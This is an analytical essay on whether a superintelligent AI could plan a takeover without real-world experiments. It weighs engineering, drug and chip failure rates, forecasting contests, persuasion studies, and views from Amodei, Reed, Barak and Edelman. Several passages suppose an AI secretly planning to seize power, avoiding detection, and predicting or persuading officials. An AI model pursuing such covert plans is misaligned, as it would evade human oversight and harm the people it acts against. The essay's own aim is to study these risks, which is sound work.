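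Lee uses Waymo's self-driving cars as a test case. By 2021 they had driven 20 million miles on real roads and 20 billion in simulation, about 25,000 times as far as a typical American drives in a lifetime. The cars crashed much less often than human drivers, but they still had trouble with odd traffic patterns and police officers giving directions, and they did not yet carry passengers on freeways. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, after driving many more miles on real roads. This supports Lee's claim that a good simulator depends on real data instead of replacing it.

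Lee's argument is too strong in one respect. A simulator can reveal failures that nobody programmed into it, because they may follow from the physical laws it includes. If the program already calculates how liquids move in a tank, nobody has to list sloshing as a hazard. Sloshing fuel is one of Lee's own examples of a rocket failure, and the second Falcon 1 flight shows how a simulation can still miss it. The simulation included the physics of the liquid but not the knock that set it moving.

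A much better reasoner might have thought of the knock, tried a thousand kinds of disturbance, and added baffles to the tank. All three Falcon 1 failures followed from facts that people knew or could have looked up, such as the effect of salt air on aluminium. That supports Yudkowsky's side. But the relevant fact is easy to pick out after an accident. Beforehand, an engineer faces an enormous number of possible disturbances and chemical reactions, most of which don't matter, and protecting a rocket against all of them would make it too heavy to fly.

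### Chips

Most new computer chips need at least one revision after the factory makes the first version, even though chips ought to be the easiest case for simulation. Their makers know exactly what each circuit should do, and the components are designed to suppress small errors.

The main evidence comes from a survey run since 2007 by the Wilson Research Group and Siemens EDA, which sells software for checking chip designs. *First-silicon success* means that a chip's first manufactured version is good enough to go into production. According to Verification Academy's *Redefining Static and Formal Verification*, 30 to 33 per cent of projects achieved this in the surveys from 2010 to 2020, except in 2018, when 26 per cent did. Flaherty's *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success* gives 24 per cent for 2022 and 14 per cent for 2024. In September 2026, Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional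 Verification Study* put the figure at 5 per cent.

The fall may be smaller than it looks. Siemens EDA changed how it recruited participants in 2024, so the earlier figures are not directly comparable with the later ones, according to its *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026). The 2026 survey had 320 participants who worked on this kind of chip, so 5 per cent is about 16 people. Many of the participants also worked on processors and AI accelerators, which are among the most complicated chips made. Siemens also has a commercial interest in reporting that chips are getting harder to check.

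Even the older figure of about one in three is low for a product that engineers can simulate so well. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) suggests that this is because a product can fail when hardware, software, power supply and real workloads come together, even if every block of the chip has passed its tests and the software has started up correctly in simulation. Separate teams often check these things, and an unstated assumption shared by two teams may go unchecked until the chip exists. Rocket engineers have the same trouble with flights, where the physics is far messier.

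AI tools haven't visibly reversed the trend. Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026) reports that 82.8 per cent of participants have moved beyond trial projects in using AI to check designs, but only 9.0 per cent describe it as broadly integrated into their work. Nobody can tell from this survey what the success rate would have been without AI.

A low success rate can also be a choice. A chip company weighs the cost of a revision against the cost of more months of checking, and is often better off manufacturing a version to see what breaks. An actor with only one attempt would check for much longer and choose a simpler design, as the Hiroshima bomb's makers did. Rates from ordinary industry therefore understate what careful designers could achieve if they had to be right the first time. But the rates suggest that such designers would have to give up a good deal of performance,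 speed or ambition to succeed.

### Drugs in people

Drug candidates fail more often than rockets, although scientists have tested each one on cells and animals before the first person takes it. The industry group BIO and two data companies counted what happened to candidates in human trials from 2011 to 2020:

| Stage | Main purpose | Share that moved on |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | Check safety in a small group | 52% |
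| Phase II | Find out whether the drug seems to work | 29% |
| Phase III | Confirm this in a large group | 58% |
| Regulatory review | Decide whether doctors may prescribe it | 91% |

Multiplying the four rates gives just under 8 per cent. Some candidates fail because the company runs out of money or changes its plans. But according to an analysis in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery*, about half of the failures in Phases II and III between 2013 and 2015 happened because the drug didn't work well enough, and about a quarter because it was unsafe.

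The low success rate in Phase II has a different cause from the failures of Falcon 1. People designed every part of the rocket, but they didn't design the human body, and a drug developer often doesn't know whether blocking a particular protein will help patients until someone tries it. A molecule may work exactly as intended and still not affect the disease.

Natural experiments can supply some of the missing knowledge. Some people are born with a gene variant that weakens the protein a drug would block, and their medical records show what happens. In 2024 Eric Minikel and colleagues reported in *Nature* that drug programmes with this kind of genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to succeed as those without it. This large improvement came from existing data, and a better reasoner could probably get more out of such data, but most candidates still fail.

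Early results for AI-designed drugs fit this pattern. Researchers at the Boston Consulting Group found that by the end of 2023, 21 of 24 AI-discovered molecules had passed Phase I, well above the usual rate, but only 4 of 10 had succeeded in Phase II. With so few trials, that 40 per cent success rate is statistically compatible with the usual 29 per cent. AI seems to have become good at designing molecules that people can tolerate, which depends on chemistry with a long experimental record. It is still uncertain whether AI is any better at choosing what to treat.

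The most encouraging case is rentosertib, a drug for a fatal scarring of the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both the protein to block and the molecule to block it with. In a trial published in 2025, patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity over 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost an average of 20. The trial had 71 patients, so the result needs to be confirmed in a larger one.

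### Proteins designed on a computer

AI has changed the odds of success most at an earlier step, the design of proteins that bind to a chosen target. Many modern medicines are antibodies, proteins that bind to one particular molecule. Until recently, companies found them by immunising animals or by screening millions or billions of candidates. In zero-shot design, a program proposes an antibody for a target without laboratory results from earlier attempts at that target. The *hit rate* is the share of proposed proteins that turn out to bind.

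For years these rates were very low. When David Baker's group at the University of Washington first designed antibodies from scratch with its program RFdiffusion, it typically had to screen thousands of designs to find a few that worked. In mid-2025 the company Chai Discovery announced a model called Chai-2, which made at most 20 designs for each of 52 targets. Of these designs, 16 per cent bound to their targets. The company estimated that the rate for earlier computational methods was less than 0.1 per cent.

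If each design had the same independent chance of success, a laboratory would need the following number of designs to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that binds:

| Hit rate | Designs needed |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 16% | 18 |
| 50% | 5 |

This is the hundredfold reduction in experiments that *Think Twice* suggested, but it does not apply to every target. If each design had had an independent 16 per cent chance of binding, 20 designs per target would have found a binder for about 97 per cent of the targets. Chai-2 found one for only half, so its successes must have clustered on some targets. Someone who needs an antibody for one particular target can't assume that 18 designs will be enough, or that another 18 will help.

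Chai measured its own model, as most companies in this field do. Adaptyv Bio, a Swiss laboratory, offers a more independent test by letting anyone submit designs and measuring them all the same way. In its 2024 competition to bind EGFR, a protein involved in many cancers, 5 of about 200 designs bound in the first round and 53 of 400 in the second. Some of the best second-round entries were modified versions of known binders, so zero-shot design does not explain all of the improvement. For small binding proteins, which are easier to design than antibodies, the makers of BindCraft, a freely available program, reported hit rates of 10 to 100 per cent, depending on the target, in *Nature* in 2025.

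These programs learned from the same archive of measured protein structures as AlphaFold, so they need fewer new experiments partly because other people had already done many. Binding to the target is also only one requirement for a drug. The protein must be stable, easy to manufacture and harmless, and then it must pass a Phase II trial, where the hard question is whether the target was the right one.

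### Laboratories that run themselves

AI systems can now choose experiments, send them to robots and revise their plans after seeing the results. The figures so far come from tasks where each trial used few resources, and they suggest that little effort went into limiting the number of trials.

In 2023 the A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, tried to make 58 inorganic compounds that computer calculations predicted would be stable. Its makers reported that it made 41 of them (71 per cent) in 17 days. Only about 37 per cent of its 355 recipes worked, so that success rate depended on second and third attempts. Other chemists disputed the result, arguing that the laboratory had misinterpreted its measurements and that none of the compounds was new. If an automated system can't interpret its results reliably, people may need to check even its apparent successes.

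OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory to look for a cheaper way to produce proteins without living cells, a technique used in research and drug manufacture. In February 2026 they reported that the model had cut production costs by about 40 per cent, after testing more than 36,000 different reactions over six rounds. The number of rounds matters more for the speed of learning, because each round gave the model a chance to revise its approach, and six is very few. The number of reactions would matter more to an actor trying to avoid detection.

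Other projects used far fewer experiments by starting from existing medicines. In 2025 the non-profit FutureHouse described Robin, a system that read the literature on a common cause of blindness, proposed drugs, and analysed the results after people had tested them on cells. After a couple of rounds it selected ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma. Robin needed few trials partly because other researchers had long ago shown that the drug is safe to use in the eye. Nobody yet knows whether ripasudil helps patients with the disease Robin was studying.

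### Marginal returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has offered the best-known general account of why greater intelligence may help a lot with one task and little with another. Economists speak of the marginal return to a resource, meaning the benefit of having a little more of it. An air force with plenty of pilots and no spare planes gains nothing by hiring another pilot. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), proposes treating intelligence the same way, and asks what else would run short once it became abundant. He lists five factors:

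- the speed of the outside world, since cells grow and people reply at their own pace
- the need for data
- intrinsic complexity, including chaos
- constraints from humans, such as laws and habits
- the laws of physics

The first two are close to Kelly's objections in "Thinkism", and Amodei uses the same example, particle physics. He adds that experiments must often be run in sequence because each depends on the last, so running many at once doesn't always shorten a project.

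But Amodei still expects AI to fit fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology into five to ten. He says much of the progress in biology comes from a few tools and techniques, that the same few people often invent them, and that they could have come much sooner. For example, biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial defence system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to turn it into a general method for editing genes. From this he infers that skill was scarcer than data, and that more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times faster. He also expects the limits to loosen over time, as AI finds quicker experiments or builds instruments that supply the missing data.

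In a footnote to *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei writes that AI systems will probably improve themselves far beyond this level, but that the effect will be smaller than people imagine because the other factors will still limit them. He made the same point in a February 2026 interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat. He doubted that a "Machine God" would achieve much more in biology than 100 million geniuses, since "at some level, you just have to try things", but he thought there was room for enormously greater skill in chess and Go. He later acknowledged that an AI with no concern for people might build automated factories on Mars. Part of the slow pace he predicts therefore comes from wanting to change society humanely, which a hostile AI would not care about doing.

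Critics on LessWrong responded that Amodei doesn't believe in superintelligence, or at least not in the kind they worry about. Others objected that this is a quarrel over words. A "country of geniuses in a datacenter", his phrase for powerful AI, would already be far more capable than any person, and he and his critics differ mainly about what a still smarter system could do. One commenter on the essay asked how anyone could be confident that none of the bottlenecks can be bypassed, when AI may put more thought into each than all of civilisation has so far.

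The critics' second reply is that human brains all run on about 20 watts, yet some scientists see in a set of results what their colleagues miss for decades. If small differences in hardware matter so much, they argue, the point where more intelligence stops helping is probably a long way off. The CRISPR example fits this argument well, but it is weaker support for doing without experiments, because the most gifted biologists do them too.

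One commenter in the same discussion raised a more fundamental question: what it means to need an experiment when the known laws of physics fit on a postcard. The commenter argued that a reasoner needs experiments to find the laws, but that after that, experiments only save computation. Others pointed out that the laws describe how things change, not how they started, so no amount of calculation from them would tell anyone what a dog is. The first commenter agreed that an AI would have to gather such facts, but doubted that it would need anywhere near as many experiments as humans do.

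The evidence from engineering supports that last claim for some tasks. The causes of failure are more informative than the overall failure rates, which reflect human attention and budgets and so are weak evidence about a system far more capable than any engineer. Better reasoning could have prevented the Falcon 1 accidents, because the relevant facts were on record, but it could not have revealed how reactor-made plutonium behaves before anyone had some to measure. It would help only slightly with drugs that fail because nobody yet knows what causes the disease. When a plan depends on facts of that kind, a superintelligence would also need the measurement, though it might find a smaller or quicker one.

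### Molecular nanotechnology

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky chose the hardest case in this dispute, a scenario that ends with tiny self-copying machines made of diamond-like material. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed building such machines molecule by molecule, with miniature versions of a factory's gears and arms. No one has built one, so there is no success rate to quote, but there is a record of attempts.

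titotal (2023), in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, reviewed that record. In the early 2000s a group led by the theorists Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle set out to build a "nanofactory". They hoped to complete the first three of four stages by 2023 and sell working nanofactories by 2030. The first step was to pick up a pair of carbon atoms with a microscopic tip, place them on a diamond surface, and pull the tip away so that they stayed behind.

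The group simulated this step in detail. The atoms bonded to both the tip and the surface, but breaking away from the surface took less energy, so they tended to stay on the tip. In one set of simulations, a tip containing germanium failed to leave the atoms behind four times out of five, and a silicon tip failed every time. The calculations also suggested that two loaded tips would fuse if they met. In a later, more detailed simulation, the germanium tip succeeded every time, which titotal found hard to believe. Only an experiment could show which result was right.

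Only one experimental team joined the project, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham. The team never reached the question that the theorists had been working on. After ten months it had only a few blurred images of the diamond surface, and without a clear image it couldn't have told whether an atom had moved. Diamond is so hard that it ruins the tip of the microscope's probe, which then has to be repaired on another material. The team moved to silicon, where it managed to operate a tiny mechanical switch. According to titotal, hardly anyone has published on the diamond approach since 2013.

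None of this proves that the machines are impossible. The project was small and short of money, chemists have built working molecular motors by other routes, and living cells already contain self-copying molecular machinery. titotal guesses that Drexler's version would take at least 60 years at the current pace, if it can be done at all. titotal expects AI to speed up calculations and parts of the laboratory work, but not to make experiments unnecessary, and thinks people would have a good chance of noticing an AI that tried to build the machines. In making that judgement, titotal considers only about the next decade and explicitly assumes there will be no sudden explosion in AI ability, while Yudkowsky has such an explosion in mind. One commenter replied that a patient AI that nobody was watching could wait weeks or months for simulations without much difficulty.

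Other commenters argued about how much the failure of one example should count. Suppose someone predicts that a saboteur will sink a ship, perhaps by blowing up the boilers, and an expert shows that the boilers can't explode. Some thought this should make the prediction at least a little less likely, especially if its author had chosen the boilers as the clearest example. Others replied that the prediction had always been about a clever saboteur, who could find another way. One bad example is weak evidence against the general claim, but if every detailed example fails when experts look at it, it becomes harder to believe that the saboteur could find another way.

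In a separate discussion, a commenter gave perhaps a 40 per cent chance that 10,000 of the world's best scientists and engineers could design working nanotechnology if they were immortal, had perfect memories and thought for a billion years. In this scenario, they could run almost no interesting experiments but could use 10³⁰ computer operations in total for simulations. By a rough calculation, that is about a million times the computing used to create the Open Molecules dataset. The commenter added that a superintelligence might be more capable still.

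The other participant in the exchange, who was running a company that hoped to build such machines, thought there was no chance, arguing that ten thousand geniuses could think for a billion years about how many fingers someone was holding up behind his back and still be guessing. The more practical objection was about how the scientists would check their model of molecules. They could compare it with published results, but many of those are wrong, and once the scientists start choosing which results to believe, they can fit many different models to the rest.

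The first commenter answered that a similar team, given only the books of 1900 and a large amount of video from the time, could probably have invented aeroplanes and rockets on the first try by making them much stronger than necessary. The reply was that this example benefits from hindsight, because everybody now knows aeroplanes can be built. Falcon 1's first three launches also failed, although its engineers had far better information than any library held in 1900.

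The finger example is unfair to the geniuses, because nothing they know bears on the number of fingers, whereas the known laws of physics apply to every joint of the machine. They just don't know which approximations to trust. A few dozen well-chosen measurements might resolve much of that uncertainty, which is why the ban on experiments matters so much in this thought experiment. The commenter offered the 40 per cent only as an intuition.

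The same commenter also doubted that the answer matters much, since weaker AI systems would probably have made humanity obsolete before anything so powerful existed. On that view, the AI that finally designed a nanofactory could use trial and error in a laboratory that people had asked it to run, even if that meant long failures like the ten months Moriarty's team spent trying to photograph a diamond.

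## Predicting and steering people and institutions

A plan for taking power has to account for people as well as physical systems, because people own the factories, issue the permits and run the power stations that an AI would need, and some of them would try to stop it. No known laws describe human behaviour nearly as precisely as chemistry describes molecules. A planner therefore has to learn from records of what people have done, but people may act differently once they notice the plan.

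### Why people are hard to plan around

People react to forecasts about themselves. Suppose 900 cars would normally cross a bridge each morning, but some drivers stay away when the radio predicts heavy traffic. If the station predicts *N* cars, 900 − *N*/2 turn up. A forecast of 900 brings only 450 cars, while a forecast of 600 brings 600. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that some public forecast will come true as long as people's reactions stay within limits and have no sudden jumps. Reactions therefore don't make prediction impossible, but the station has to know how strongly drivers react. The obvious way to find out is to broadcast a few forecasts and count the cars.

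People would react only to the parts of an AI's secret plan they could see, such as a large order for equipment or an odd request. The AI could learn from past orders and requests how people usually respond to them, but it would have no past cases of people discovering what it really wanted.

Opponents can also make themselves unpredictable on purpose. Suppose a guard watches one of two doors each night and picks the door by tossing a coin. Even a very intelligent intruder will choose the unwatched door only half the time, and has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting through ten nights in a row. Real guards have habits that a patient observer could learn, but they can change those habits after a break-in or let a computer pick the door.

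Useful knowledge is also scattered. In a 1945 essay, the economist Friedrich Hayek pointed out that an economy depends on many local and temporary facts that only the people on the spot know, such as which machine is idle this week. Prices let everyone else act on this knowledge without collecting it, because a shortage that one supplier notices soon raises the product's price for all buyers.

### Reed's argument about practice

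Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, builds on Hayek to argue that an AI cannot become good at everything inside a data centre. Many people expect that once AI systems can do AI research, they will quickly improve themselves into superintelligences before the outside world notices. Reed thinks an isolated AI would only get better at its own tests. He takes his title from Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people start aiming at it. His argument has five steps:

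1. Nobody gets good at most things without practice. Reed thinks present AI systems have such uneven abilities because they are good at what companies let them practise.
2. AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise most things. For most jobs, the internet contains advice and commentary but no record of somebody doing the work. Computer code is an exception, because the text is the work.
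3. Learning more from each example doesn't help if there are no examples.
4. Simulation can't fill the gap. An AI cannot check a simulation of a skill that nobody has shown it, and in a market the relevant facts depend on preferences that people have not yet revealed.
5. AI systems will therefore get the data only by working in the real economy, which takes time.

Reed's boldest claim, in the fourth step, is that some data about people do not exist yet, whereas other writers say that such data are hard to collect. Someone who has never seen a product may not decide what they would pay for it until it is in front of them with a price on it. Reed compares a newly escaped AI to himself playing *Twilight Imperium*, a board game that takes about twelve hours. He prepares for weeks, and within five minutes the other players have made his plans almost worthless.

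However, people can often predict a choice that nobody has made yet. A baker knows roughly how many loaves customers will buy tomorrow, before any of them has decided, because tomorrow resembles many earlier days. Reed's claim is therefore strong for new products and unfamiliar crises, and weak for routine behaviour. His board game is in between, since a player who had studied the same opponents in fifty earlier games would surely plan better.

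Reed also considers an AI that learns as it goes, as people do. He argues that researchers in a data centre couldn't tell a good learning method from a bad one without a varied set of real problems to try it on. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are some evidence against this, because Astra mastered unfamiliar games in fewer actions than a typical person who succeeded at them. But those games are much simpler than a market, and OpenAI had years of customer feedback when it developed Astra.

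The argument is much less reassuring about an AI already in wide use, because its work could supply the missing data. Reed expects companies to deploy AI throughout the economy to collect that data. He concedes that an AI company could also build its own factories and have the workers wear cameras and motion sensors, or learn from its own staff's use of its models for coding and some legal and marketing work. An AI trained in these ways would still lack practice at fighting its employers.

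### How well people predict people

Researchers have found that data and expertise are of limited help in predicting human lives. In the Fragile Families Challenge, Matthew Salganik, Ian Lundberg and colleagues used a study that had followed American children from birth. They gave 160 teams nearly 13,000 variables on 4,242 families, covering the years up to age 9. For half of the families, the teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. They could see the outcomes for the other half.

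The researchers published the results in 2020. They scored each prediction by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average for everyone. The best scores were about 0.2 for school grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 means the typical error is only about 11 per cent smaller than from guessing the average, and an R² of 0.05 means it is less than 3 per cent smaller. The best entries, many of which used machine learning, did only slightly better than a simple formula with four variables.

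The teams had outcomes for only about 2,000 families to learn from, and the rest of their information was at least six years old. Lundberg and colleagues later interviewed 40 of the families and found that important influences on the children's lives had occurred after the last survey or weren't covered by it. An AI that could read an official's current emails would have far more information about that official than the teams had about any family. But the Challenge suggests that better methods add very little when the relevant facts are missing.

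Experts also have trouble predicting what will change people's behaviour. Katherine Milkman and colleagues reported in 2021 on a trial with 61,293 members of an American gym chain. Thirty scientists had designed 54 four-week programmes to encourage exercise, and 45 per cent of them significantly increased weekly gym visits. Professors of public health, professionals who design such programmes, and members of the public forecast the results, but their forecasts barely correlated with how well the programmes worked. Another trial tested 22 text messages on nearly 690,000 Walmart pharmacy customers. Neither experts nor laypeople predicted that the best message would be the one telling customers a flu vaccine was "waiting for you".

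Ranking the gym programmes was difficult partly because they were all sensible and had fairly similar effects. Experts can do much better when the options differ more. In a 2018 study by Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope, 208 academics predicted how hard people would work at a dull typing task under 15 kinds of incentive. The average of their forecasts was close to the real results and beat 96 per cent of the individual forecasts. An AI that can run many copies of itself could easily pool many opinions, though the copies would tend to share the same mistakes.

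Technology firms constantly test their ideas about people by showing a change to some users and comparing them with the rest. Ron Kohavi, who ran such tests at Microsoft, and Stefan Thomke wrote in 2017 that about a third of the changes tested there helped, a third made no difference and a third did harm. At Google and Bing, Microsoft's search engine, only 10 to 20 per cent helped. One of the best ideas in Bing's history was a small change to how it displayed advertising headlines. Managers ignored it for more than six months. When an engineer tested it, it raised revenue by 12 per cent, or more than $100 million a year in the United States alone.

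If a third of such ideas work, a plan that needs five independent ones to work would succeed only once in 243 attempts. Most real plans would have better odds, since engineers have already made the easy improvements to a mature search engine, and a planner could choose safer steps. The firms also have little reason to guess well, because they can test an idea within days and drop it if it fails. But the people who proposed these changes knew their products well and had records of earlier tests, and many of their changes still did harm. The optimizer's curse predicts this kind of disappointment.

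### Simulated people

Language models make it possible to run such tests without telling anyone. In 2024 Luke Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate participants in 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with 476 measured effects, where 1 would mean a perfect straight-line match. The correlation was 0.90 for studies still unpublished when OpenAI trained the model, so GPT-4 was not just remembering the answers. Newer models may do better.

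In those experiments, people typically read a short text and answered questions straight away. Hewitt and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on nine very large studies, some conducted in the field, that each compared many treatments. Its predictions were less accurate there, but at least as good as those of human experts. GPT-4 also tended to overestimate the size of effects. A planner could use such a model to discard bad ideas, but would be unwise to trust its estimates of effect size.

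Predicting a particular person is harder. Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each in 2024 and gave the transcripts to a language model, which then answered a long social survey in the role of each person. The model matched people's answers 85 per cent as well as they matched their own when they retook the survey two weeks later. A high score doesn't require an accurate copy of each person, because many survey questions have an answer that most people with a similar background would give.

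In 2025 researchers at Columbia University made "digital twins" of people from their answers to hundreds of earlier questions, then compared the twins with the real people in 19 new studies. The average correlation between a twin's answers and the real person's was only about 0.2, which accounts for about 4 per cent of the differences between people. That is close to the lower scores in the Fragile Families Challenge. In 2024 James Bisbee and colleagues found that simulated survey respondents' average answers were close to real people's, but that their answers varied too little and were sensitive to small changes in the instructions.

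### AI in forecasting tournaments

Forecasting tournaments test skills closer to those a planner needs, because forecasters must submit their predictions before the answers exist. Earlier claims that AI matched the best human forecasters mostly relied on questions whose answers were already known. *AI forecasting in 2026* explains that these results are hard to trust because information about the outcome can leak into the AI's research.

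In a live comparison run by the forecasting platform Metaculus between January and April 2026, ten professional forecasters and a team of the best AI systems gave probabilities on the same 99 questions about politics, business, science and other subjects. On a scale where zero means the two teams did equally well, the AI team scored −1.25, with a plausible range from −4.87 to 2.37. In the previous contest, in the second quarter of 2025, it had scored −20.03. The professionals did better on 64 per cent of the questions, but the AI team often won by larger margins. Individually, nine of the ten professionals beat every AI. In February, Metaculus (2026) had projected that AI would not pass its professionals until mid-2027.

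On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that other AIs came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winner, estimates he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. But the cup's entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and its questions cover only about four months.

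A separate benchmark, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that AI systems had probably caught up. Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, disputed this in *Not So Fast*, objecting that the human forecasts all come from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems have kept improving. It had earlier complained in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that the questions settled so far are mostly the shortest-term ones.

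ForecastBench also offers a rough test of Hayek's view of prices. On some questions, forecasters can see the current price on a prediction market, where people bet on what will happen. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) found that by August no forecaster, human or AI, had reliably beaten the price it was given, and 442 of them had done worse. On these questions, even strong forecasters added little to what the bettors collectively knew.

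Some traders beat such markets. Hindustan Times reports that a developer at the forecasting company Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the exchange Kalshi. But this was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, and among so many traders, a few will do extremely well by luck.

A planner also needs to forecast what will happen if it takes a particular action, which these contests rarely test. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts there expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind the best people.

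A correct answer to an "if" question may still not show how to change the outcome. Suppose a forecaster correctly says that the economy is more likely to be bad if the opposition wins the next election. The reason may be that a bad economy makes voters choose the opposition, in which case keeping the opposition out of power wouldn't necessarily help the economy. To measure whether AI systems can tell causation from correlation, the institute uses a strategy game because researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what follows, which they can't do with a real election.

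Forecasters have also done badly at predicting AI progress, where the past was a poor guide. According to Astral Codex Ten, top human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In summer 2026 they gave AI only a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems (famous open questions in mathematics) that year. Good forecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened and adjust slightly. An AI planning a takeover would have no similar events to start from.

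### Out-persuading experts

An AI that cannot predict what someone will do may still be able to change their mind. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest direct comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders, covering 18,978 written conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a human or an AI without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes.

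The human persuaders included canvassers from a fundraising firm and debaters who had reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition. The researchers offered prizes of up to £1,000 to most groups and let the debaters choose the topics. This table shows how many points each group moved opinion, compared with a chat about something unrelated:

| Persuaders | Preparation | Average shift |
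|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the topics | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8 hours of paid research and 1.5 of live practice | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 16 hours of paid research and 7 of live practice | 9.7 |
| AI | Instructions to persuade by giving information | About 13 |

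During the coaching, the debaters could talk to the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations, but they still lost. The best individual persuader's estimated effect was about 4 points below the AI's.

The AI's advantage came from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI down and shortened its replies to match, it did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups, persuasion rose with the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation, whether or not the claims were true. Participants were also bad at spotting false claims.

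In a final experiment, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, chatting with the AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence, and chatting with canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity increased it by about 7 pence.

When the researchers contacted people again 5 to 10 months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither kind of conversation had a measurable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. The participants were also volunteers paid to have a long conversation with a stranger, and an AI may find it much harder to get 14 minutes of a busy official's attention.

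Reed could reply that the internet already records written argument in full, as it does code. Forecasting is less fully recorded, but AI forecasters seem to have a similar advantage in speed. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, says an AI can do a week's research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. It could check past cases for almost every part of a forecast, where a person would have to rely on judgement.

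### Does long-range planning pay?

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022) that superior intelligence would be of little use for long-range strategy. They distinguish between short-term and long-term work. A program or a bridge design is short-term in their sense, because people can judge it as soon as it is finished. A company's ten-year strategy is long-term, because nobody can be confident that it is good until the company has carried it out.

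They accept that AI may far surpass people at short-term work, and that someone may build an AI that plans successfully over years. But an AI trying to take over would have to beat people who had short-term AI systems of their own, such as a leader with AI engineers and advisers. They compare this to a company run entirely by AI competing with one that has a human chief executive and AI staff.

Barak and Edelman doubt that a company run by AI would have a large advantage. They think society has something like the prediction horizon of a chaotic system, beyond which even the cleverest forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb. On this view, intelligence helps most with questions that are neither trivial nor hopeless, and elaborate strategies with many moves and countermoves would mostly lie beyond the horizon.

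Barak and Edelman use test scores from the Swedish army to argue that processing information is not the key to leadership. Men who later ran companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, and future mayors about 0.6, compared with 1.2 for future doctors. If processing information were the key, they argue, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent, about three standard deviations above average.

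They also think long-range skill is hard to train. If an AI is rewarded only at the end of a task, and each step might lead to a dead end, the training signal shrinks exponentially as the task gets longer. With a 10 per cent chance of a dead end at each step, about 35 per cent of ten-step attempts reach the end, but only about 1 in 38,000 hundred-step attempts do.

The Swedish scores are weak evidence because they show who gets these jobs, which depends on factors such as ambition, family and charm, and not how much better a company would do under a cleverer leader. They also cover only the human range of ability. A better test is how well people forecast as events get further away. Hindustan Times describes research by Barbara Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did at 60 days. If so, skill is still valuable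 when forecasting most of a year ahead. The 2026 tournaments covered months, so whether AI would gain much over several years remains untested.

A successful plan also need not depend on a distant forecast, because an AI could follow a closed-loop plan, adjusting its actions as it sees their results. Barak and Edelman's argument is much weaker against an AI that slowly gathers money, skill and trust than against one that must predict its opponents' moves far in advance. A commenter on their essay adds that they have to show that no long-range strategy would work, since an AI needs to find only one that does.

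The point that human opponents would have AI help has held up well. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that hedge funds already use AI forecasters, and that one forecasting company has worked for the British government. Such help protects people only if the AI systems they consult are not working against them.

Barak and Edelman were also sceptical about social manipulation, arguing that being cleverer doesn't help much when you want a dog to give up its bone. The persuasion experiments partly support them. The AI had no advantage over coached debaters when both argued at the same speed and length, which suggests that cleverer arguments bring diminishing returns. But Barak and Edelman overlooked how much an AI could gain by making more arguments in the same time.

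### AI as a normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a related position in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, at a pace that depends on how quickly people and institutions can adapt. They think discussions of risk should focus on power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, rather than intelligence. Because people have always gained power from tools, they think an AI should be compared with people who use AI.

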